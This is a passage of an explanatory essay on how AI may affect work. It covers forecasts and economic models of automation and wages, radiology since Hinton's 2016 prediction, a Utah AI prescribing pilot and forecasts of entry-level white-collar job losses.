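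Several of these points depend on the definition of "strong AGI", by which the five mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually, and people whose tasks disappear will probably be able to move to others. If somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the effects will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed in that case.

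They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it may soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They want outside audits and whistleblower protections, and they oppose giving present systems control of anything critical. All five consider a secret, rapid rise in AI capability dangerous.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect strong AGI to follow soon after AI companies automate their own research. But Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can build it only through long experience in the real world, which laboratories can't speed up. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

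Some points of agreement have already weakened. In 2025 all five expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, with Kokotajlo's median at 2030 and Lifland's at 2035. A year later both put their median date for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The five had also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's proofs have put that expectation in doubt more than two years before that date.

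## Economic models that give opposite answers

In economists' models of AI, as in the joint statement, much depends on whether anyone builds strong AGI. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect a small share of tasks within ten years and calculates that it will raise productivity by less than 1 percent. Anton Korinek, Donghyun Suh and Pascual Restrepo ask what happens once machines can do everything and find that almost all income may go to the owners of machines. All four economists describe the economy as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can do, an approach that Acemoglu and Restrepo developed together. They disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions.

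### Acemoglu's small number

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings in one part of an economy add up. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, this productivity rises by approximately

share of the economy that those tasks make up × average cost saving on them.

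If a country spends $5 of every $100 on certain tasks and AI makes them 14 percent cheaper, the country saves 70 cents of every $100, or 0.7 percent.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that 19.9 percent of US work is exposed to AI. He then assumes that firms will find AI worth using on only 23 percent of that work within ten years, a share he takes from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. For the saving, he averages two experiments and gets 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent, and

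0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu gave the same result in Fortune (2024). His 4.6 percent is probably the origin of the 5 percent that Suleyman cited, though it refers to tasks and not to jobs.

An earlier draft put the gain at 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) comments that 0.71 percentage points would be plausible as a yearly figure, which is ten times as much. Larger inputs soon produce gains of that size:

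| Share of the economy affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.58% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

The rule is an approximation for small changes, so the last row is rough. If costs fell from $100 to $75, the same budget would buy a third more, not a quarter more.

The second row shows what happens if firms use AI on all the exposed work instead of 23 percent of it. Assuming 23 percent cuts the estimate by more than three quarters, and that assumption has become less plausible. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Firms also have to pay for integration and checking, which have not become cheaper nearly as fast, so the right figure may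 be above 23 percent but below 100.

### What the estimate leaves out

In Acemoglu's framework, AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks, helping people with tasks they still do, improving machines that already work without people, and creating new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this list to criticise his estimate. The economist Noah Smith endorses that criticism in Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, and complains that Acemoglu assumes the last two away. Acemoglu does discuss new tasks, but mostly harmful ones, such as producing misinformation. Smith's counterexample is the electric factory, which needed people to run new machine tools, control quality and plan production. Nobody could have found those gains in 1900 by calculating how much money a motor would save over a steam engine.

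New products cause a similar problem, because a medicine that doesn't exist yet has no cost for AI to reduce. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out faster research. He replies that large scientific advances from AI are unlikely to matter within ten years. He also thinks his estimate may be too generous, because the experiments he used measured fairly easy tasks, such as routine writing, whereas much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success. When he allowed for this in his draft, the gain fell to less than 0.55 percent. In Fortune, he adds that AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but only if the models were much more reliable.

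His point about hard tasks still fits OpenAI's and METR's findings on everyday research. But leaving out research looks riskier than it did in 2024, now that AI has settled famous mathematical problems, though a theorem adds to output only once someone finds a use for it.

A small productivity gain could still be bad for workers. Tawil imagines a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one employee to watch them. If the machines cost nearly as much as the three lost salaries, the shop saves very little, so it has little reason to cut prices or hire people for other work. Even if Acemoglu's calculation is right about productivity, then, AI could still displace many workers.

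### Korinek and Suh's race between machines and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank all the tasks in human work by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need to do them. They define tasks narrowly, so a task is closer to "recall a theory" than to "teach economics". At that level, they argue, new occupations only recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, for instance, sets a goal, writes some text, reads the answer and judges it, all of which people did long before ChatGPT. Their model therefore has none of the new tasks on which Acemoglu's critics rely.

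In one economic model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite human brain suggests, machines will eventually be able to do all of them. If there is no maximum, there will always be some that machines cannot do.

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. When machines produce more, the tasks that still need people become more valuable. But workers also have to crowd into fewer tasks, where they are less scarce. With a fixed amount of capital, wages therefore rise at first and then fall. Labour loses its scarcity completely once the automated share of tasks reaches

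K / (K + L),

where K is capital and L is labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or 91 percent. Wages in this example rise until machines do about four fifths of the tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before the share reaches 91 percent. Beyond that point, output is

Y = A(K + L),

where A is productivity. One more worker adds A to output, exactly as much as one more unit of capital. The economy can keep growing by adding machines, but the wage stays at A.

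In reality people also save and invest, which makes labour scarcer again, so Korinek and Suh simulate a race between automation and investment:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
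| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With their parameters, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year.

An endless supply of human tasks is not enough to protect wages, because speed matters too, as Korinek stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the long run, capital in the simulations grows at

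(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18 percent a year,

where ρ measures impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. As long as machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation is good for wages, which grow twice as fast as automation proceeds. Above 9 percent, investment can't keep up. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year, and above 18 percent they collapse, even though some tasks will always be beyond the machines.

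These thresholds depend heavily on A. Setting it to 0.5 means that machines produce half their own worth every year, even with hardly any people. With A at 0.2, capital would grow by only 3 percent a year in the long run, and wages would collapse if machines took over more than 3 percent of the remaining tasks annually. Slower economic growth would thus leave workers more exposed to automation.

When Korinek and Suh add a fixed natural resource, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

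Firms in the model also adopt machines as soon as doing so is profitable, so the model leaves out the delays on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their case. It assumes the first three links of the displacement argument and examines the fourth.

### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do any work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. Work is supplementary if growth can continue without more of it, as may be true of hospitality, the arts or academic economics.

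Suppose machines do everything except deliver food. Their output keeps growing, but deliveries cannot exceed what people can carry, so each extra delivery becomes more valuable. Eventually it becomes worth using computing power for deliveries too. By this reasoning, machines end up doing all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work because it isn't valuable enough to automate.

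If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the world's computing power and H is the amount it would take to replace every worker. Wages equal the value of the computing power that a worker saves. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows, even if nobody's pay is cut.

That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, or roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for eight billion people. He puts all the world's computers together at 10^21, based on a 2023 source. On these figures, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match humanity, and nearly seven more times to reduce labour's share to 1 percent. The number of doublings is extremely uncertain because an AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

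Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could raise total output by going back to producing things without AI, and in a competitive market they would already have done so.

Restrepo's result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's, but the two papers compare full automation with different starting points. Restrepo starts with an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start with one in which machines already do 61 percent of the tasks, which makes the remaining human work scarce and well paid. In their model, too, the wage under full automation is A, the same as in a world with no machines. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't show that workers would keep today's wages. He also acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, because workers without AI would have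 to compete for them with the AI economy.

The results in both papers are more hopeful when AI also does research. In Restrepo's version, technology then multiplies the whole formula for output, so wages can rise as technology improves. Labour's share of income still shrinks, because income from computing power grows faster.

The transition depends on whether computing power or algorithms are in short supply. If computing power is scarce, wages for each skill change gradually as machines take over one task after another. If algorithms are scarce, the pay for a skill can drop suddenly when someone works out how to automate the last task that needed it.

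### Comparative advantage

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith argues that people could have good jobs even if AI were better at everything. He uses the principle of comparative advantage, which says that producers should specialise in what they do best relative to their other options. Suppose that an hour of work is worth these amounts (Smith provides all of them except the $50):

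| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using one unit of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person | $200 | $50 |

The AI is five times better at medicine than the person, but it gives up $2,000 of engineering for each hour it spends with patients. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees patients, they produce $2,200 an hour together. If they swap, they produce $1,050, and the AI alone can produce only $2,000. Hiring the person adds $200 an hour, so there is a paid job for them.

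The argument requires AI to be limited in quantity, because otherwise it could do both jobs. The price of AI also limits the person's wage, because the AI needs only 12 minutes to match an hour of their medical work. When a unit of computing power rents for $2,000 an hour, those 12 minutes cost $400, and the person is the cheaper choice. If the rent falls to $100, nobody will pay the person more than $20 an hour. At $10, the limit is $2, which is too little to live on even though the person still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

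Smith replies to this objection that AI will never become so abundant that its other uses stop mattering. He argues that more AI makes society richer, richer people want more from AI, and so the value of its best uses keeps rising. Restrepo's model supports part of this. The price of computing power in it never falls to zero, however much of it exists, but without progress in research the price settles at a constant instead of rising forever.

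AI is limited in quantity for now. Another report on Epoch AI's list estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if the agents use frontier models. The upper figure is about the size of the US labour force, and agents can work around the clock. With efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of agents. Scarcity may therefore protect people for some years if their work needs the best models, but it offers much less protection to people whose work a cheaper model can do.

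### Competition for land and energy

Smith accepts that the argument is weaker still if AI and people need the same resources. If AI's owners can profitably use ever more electricity and land for computing, they may bid up prices until people can't afford food. He doubts this will happen, partly because the cost of chip factories will limit computing power before energy does, and partly because governments would intervene. He still recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

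Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where L now includes AI workers and W is a fixed resource such as land. The wage is what one more worker adds, and it is proportional to A × L^(a−1) × K^b. To see how this works, let a be 0.6, b 0.3 and c 0.1, and suppose AI makes the workforce a thousand times larger. If capital stays the same, wages fall by 94 percent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, they fall by only half, and a doubling of productivity would cancel even that.

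So the outcome depends on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for scarce land. Barnett thinks it could for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which seems physically impossible. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. The physical limit is a good reason to expect growth to end someday, but it is almost no help in predicting wages in 2045. For that date, his case depends on AI workers multiplying faster than factories and railways, which nobody has yet observed.

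### The comparison with horses

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, warned decades ago that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows that horses did well through many earlier technological advances. A horse could tow about 50 times as much on a canal as it could pull on a road, yet total demand for horses held up because people shipped more goods. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines later became able to do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 the US horse population had fallen by 85 percent.

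Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. In the post's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul a load of five ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. A farmer with three acres to plough should have the horse plough one, which frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. If hauling earns 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse contributes $2 a day, but if it costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, but stables and care still cost money.

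The horse example refutes the idea that some economic law guarantees everyone a living wage. It is much weaker as a forecast, because people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote and learn new trades. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, expects people to direct much of the wealth that AI creates towards human pursuits.

In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks where customers spend the money that automation saves them. Human labour would become worthless only if nothing anyone bought involved human work at any stage. If people spend 15 percent of their money on things like elder care and live performance, and workers receive 30 percent of that, labour's share of income is at least 4.5 percent (0.15 × 0.30). Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on his two assumed figures.

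With a share that small, the economy would also have to grow a great deal to keep workers' total pay from falling. If workers receive about 60 percent of income today, the economy would have to reach about 13 times its current size before a 4.5 percent share matched their current total pay. That would take about 16 years at the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but about 130 years at 2 percent.

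Albrecht argues that people will keep paying for human work, citing the shift in spending towards services as countries have grown richer. He also cites an experiment in which exclusive ownership raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-made art by 21 percent. He contrasts this evidence with an argument by the economist Philip Trammell, who thinks that AI will keep inventing products that compete for the same money. Original Coca-Cola, for instance, fell from half of the US soft-drink market to less than a fifth as new drinks appeared. The shift to services happened while machines could not provide most services, so it's uncertain whether it will continue once they can.

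### Low wages or no work

The models of full automation predict low pay, not unemployment, when demand for labour collapses, because Korinek, Suh and Restrepo all assume that wages adjust until everyone has work. In practice, a minimum wage may prevent employers from offering such low pay, and people with savings or benefits may refuse it. The same fall in demand could then lead to mass unemployment in one country and badly paid jobs in another.

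Even if machines could do every task, wages and employment would still depend on the supply of computing power, on investment, on scarce resources and on what societies allow. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible if people choose to keep enough jobs human, such as those of priests and judges. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, but society would have to give up a growing share of its potential output.

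## Radiology after Hinton's 2016 prediction

Nobody can yet observe the economy that Korinek, Suh and Restrepo model, in which machines can do everything. Radiology offers a smaller test, because the best-known forecast that AI would replace a whole occupation has now reached its deadline. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.

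### The forecast and Hinton's revision

Hinton made his prediction in Toronto, at a conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. In the fullest version of his remarks, given in MRIquestions' *Is the singularity near*, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already. His deadline therefore fell between 2021 and 2026.

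The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, what the law requires and how many scans doctors order.

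In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. Even if the prediction covered only image analysis, its timing was wrong, since general AI models still did worse than radiologists on hard scans in 2025. The narrower prediction also doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, because a country needs new ones if the rest of their work remains.

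Employers in the United States already struggle to hire radiologists, and following Hinton's advice to stop training them would have made hiring harder. If about 1,000 Americans a year had not begun the five to six years of training from 2017 onward, four or five classes, or 4,000 to 5,000 radiologists, would now be missing.

### Employment, pay and tools since 2016

| United States | Latest figure |
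|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Training places, 2025 | 1,208, a record and 4% more than in 2024 |
| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year |
| Job postings, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
| Caseload, 2018 to early 2025 | Up 25% |
| AI devices authorised for radiology, early 2026 | 1,041 of 1,357 in all of medicine |

Most of these figures come from *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The number of training places comes from an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes, and the device count comes from *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026). The device count covers devices that the Food and Drug Administration allows companies to sell and doesn't measure how much hospitals use them.

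Mousa also reports that radiologists earned 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that time, so their pay rose by roughly a tenth after inflation.

The number of radiologists has grown by about 1 percent a year, while caseload has grown by about 3.2 percent. If the caseload figure means the total number of scans, each radiologist was reading about 17 percent more of them in early 2025 than in 2018. Better software, longer hours or both may explain the increase. Some hospitals have hired much faster than the country as a whole. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mayo is a single, famous hospital, so its hiring is a poor guide to hiring at other hospitals.

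Eadicicco cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that employment in radiology will grow by a further 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Like Hinton's prediction, this is a forecast and could also be wrong.

### Narrow tools and unfamiliar hospitals

The best-supported explanation for Hinton's mistake is that the AI tools could do only small parts of the work of reading scans. Mousa writes that most of them are built to detect one condition in one type of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to run dozens of models and combine their results.

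False alarms add up when a hospital runs many detection tools. Suppose a tool looks for a disease that 1 patient in 100 has, finds 90 percent of cases, and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy scans. In 1,000 scans it will flag 9 real cases and about 50 healthy people, so roughly five flags in six are wrong. If a hospital runs ten such tools on every scan and their errors are independent, about 40 percent of healthy patients will have at least one flag. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, observes in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check each flag.

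This limit is loosening. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a company announcement from November 2026, describes models that examine a whole scan and draft a report for a radiologist to edit. The company ran them on 237,905 old scans to look for 50 conditions, far more than older tools could handle. Expert panels confirmed enough new findings to raise detection by about 40 percent on average. That figure includes what the models added but not what they missed, and the company sells the product.

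A second possible explanation is that models are less accurate in hospitals whose patients and scanners differ from those in their training data. Epic's sepsis tool failed in this way, but the recent evidence from radiology is thin. SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, took a model trained on more than five million chest X-rays and trained it further on 150,000 of the company's own. The share of lung nodules the model found rose from 62.6 to 80.8 percent, with a modest increase in false alarms. This suggests that a model can miss nearly twice as many nodules without local training, but also that such training can fix much of the problem. Poor transfer therefore looks like a temporary obstacle.

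### The rest of the job

Many commentators, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, say that Hinton confused a task with a job. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time. Radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors, teach, and decide which images to take. Some perform operations guided by live images.

The distinction between tasks and jobs is correct, but it explains less about the past decade than people usually claim. Radiologists still make the diagnoses, so nobody has yet seen what happens to the job when software makes them instead. If AI did all the diagnosis and nothing else changed, the same number of scans would need a third fewer radiologists. Keeping them all employed would take 50 percent more scans, or about 13 years of growth at the recent rate of 3.2 percent a year. A sudden change would therefore eliminate jobs even though most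 of the work remained, unless radiologists spent the time they saved on other things. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks they would.

### Law, insurance and payment

American hospitals have a strong reason to keep a doctor involved, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. If a company retrains an approved model, it needs approval again. Mousa adds that insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients at once. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Ángel Morales says that EU law classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires effective human supervision.

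These rules matter, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Few hospitals would have dismissed their radiologists in 2020 even if the law had let them, because the available software could not replace them. The rules matter more as the software improves, though they may also have slowed that improvement. One engineer told Eadicicco that getting a tool to market can take around eight years, including development and clinical tests. At that speed, a tool that reaches hospitals in 2026 would have been started in 2018.

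### More scans to read

Demand for radiologists also grew because doctors ordered more scans. AI probably contributed, since it can produce a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so each machine can scan more patients in a day. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish society of radiologists, says that AI has often paradoxically raised demand for reports. His colleague Álvaro Palazón says that software can also create work by mistaking a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour, after which the patient may need another test.

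It is hard to say how much of the 25 percent increase AI caused, because Americans also got older and more of them gained health insurance. Either change would have raised demand without AI. The increase still explains why the labour AI saved did not lead to redundancies.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk ones while two read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas.

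The trial's earlier results showed a 44 percent reduction in the number of readings. Using one reader instead of two halves the readings per mammogram, so nearly nine in ten mammograms must have gone to a single reader.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They mainly wanted to know whether fewer readings would miss more cancers, so they counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years.

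| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the upper limit of 1.18 was just within that margin. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

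Screening with AI had higher sensitivity and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have caught some of the 76 extra cancers. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, and a trial of this length cannot distinguish between the two.

The trial supports both sides of the argument about employment. AI removed almost half of one kind of skilled work without measurable harm, which is more than sceptics would have expected. Yet a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the saving under this design cannot exceed 50 percent. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they could match the saving only by having no radiologist read some of them.

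### General models on hard scans

General chatbots, which are not limited to one condition, are a newer challenge. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked four radiologists, four trainees and five general models to give a single diagnosis for each of 50 difficult scans. About three months later, the same team repeated the test with a newer model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

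| Test | Radiologists | Trainees | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 50 cases | 83% | 45% | 30% (GPT-5) |
| November 2025, same cases | 83% | 45% | 57% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| July 2026, 200 cases, new scoring | 988.7 of 2,000 points | No figure | 758 points (Claude Fable 5) |

The July results come from The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model had nearly caught up with the radiologists. The new scoring also counts confidence, so a confident right answer earns 10 points, a confident wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. If two models can each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases, one that answers everything with full confidence scores 1,200 − 800 = 400 points, while one that answers "I don't know" to the other 80 scores 1,200. A hospital could give the second model the easy scans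 and keep doctors for the rest, but it couldn't do this with the first, whose wrong answers look as confident as its right ones.

The test uses deliberately hard cases and a handful of human readers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary chest X-rays. It is still a better guide than professional exams. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that o3 was one of the two best models on that exam in 2025. The same model scored only 23 percent on Datta's hard cases. The speed of improvement matters more for a forecast than the level in any one month. Anyone who took the gap of 53 percentage points in September 2025 as proof that radiologists were safe would have had to reconsider by November.

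### Utah's prescribing pilot

The legal limits can move as well. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the doctors' role shrinks:

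1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month.

If the service reached 10,000 patients with one prescription each, doctors might review as few as 1,450 of the prescriptions, and only the first 100 before the patient could use the medicine. Because 100 is a small sample, the true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be as high as 3 percent even if the doctors found none in those 100.

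Utah normally lets only licensed people prescribe, and it set that law aside for the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement. It preserves patients' right to sue under other laws if the product physically harms them, but it is less clear who would pay. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health-law professor Michelle Mello says of an earlier pilot that courts have not settled whether the company behind a prescribing AI takes on the doctor's usual responsibility.

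That earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, only renewed prescriptions that doctors had already written. The state's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it, and the state dropped two drugs from the list but kept the programme. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two further pilots that Utah has approved, one that refills prescriptions and one that plans pelvic-floor exercises.

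Utah's pilot weakens any argument that treats a doctor's approval as a permanent requirement. The state went from renewals to new prescriptions within a year, and its reasons, long waits and a shortage of staff, also apply to radiology. However, acne cream is about the easiest case a regulator could choose, and one state's temporary exemption does not change what Medicare pays for.

### How far radiology is a guide

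Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. A canary may die from gas or from illness, but if it lives, the miners can be confident that the air is safe. Radiology looked like the occupation most exposed to AI, so he takes its survival as good news for other occupations.

Radiology's experience since 2016 counts against Hinton's timetable, and against inferring from a tool's success at one task that the job will soon disappear. Training places reached a record number even as hundreds of AI products were approved. But this doesn't show that the job is safe from more capable AI. For most of the decade, AI could not read scans as broadly as a radiologist can, so the occupation survived a weaker technology than the one Hinton had in mind. Herpfer makes a similar distinction, expecting most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI makes a leap to something like AGI.

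The shortage could also speed up automation. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years. If the number of scans kept increasing at 3.2 percent a year, it would be 2.6 times as high by the end of that period, and each radiologist would have to read about twice as many as now. Seven years of data are far too few to extrapolate over 30 years, but even half that growth would give hospitals a strong reason to want software that reads some scans without a radiologist. At first, such software might only fill vacancies, but a medical graduate who starts training in 2027 will qualify in 2032 or 2033 and may hope to work into the 2060s.

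## Entry-level office work in the United States

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because software could read only some of their scans. Junior office workers may have less protection, since a first-year analyst or paralegal spends much of the day summarising, drafting and checking documents, tasks that language models do well. Dario Amodei's warning about such jobs is the most specific displacement forecast still open. Its deadline is May 2030, so the evidence so far covers less than a third of the forecast period.

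### The forecast and its restatements

Amodei warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He gave no probability and did not define "entry-level" or "white-collar". According to the article, he and others feared that employers would stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally give existing jobs to AI agents, almost overnight once they saw the savings.

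He has returned to the subject often, and his emphasis has changed. In a television interview in November 2025, he again spoke of one to five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the forecast in an essay in January 2026. If the forecast period restarted with every interview, it would never end, so a fair test has to count from May 2025.

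By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to fill the working day and people become ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheaper. But Amodei added that AI was advancing faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy's ability to adjust.

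A month later he was more pessimistic again, and argued that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology. In September Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to US jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) presented them under a headline about losing that share within four years. Amodei's figure is different, because it refers to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The two figures would represent the same number of jobs only if 40 percent of white-collar jobs were entry-level.

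Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no such effect yet. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises an essay he published in July. McCrory reported that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with less exposed workers. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by the summer of 2027. If he is right, Amodei's forecast will by then have less than three years left to come true.

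### Unemployment since the warning

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). The economist Luis Garicano points out in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* that October's rate of 4.1 percent was half a point above the rate when ChatGPT came out, but lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999.

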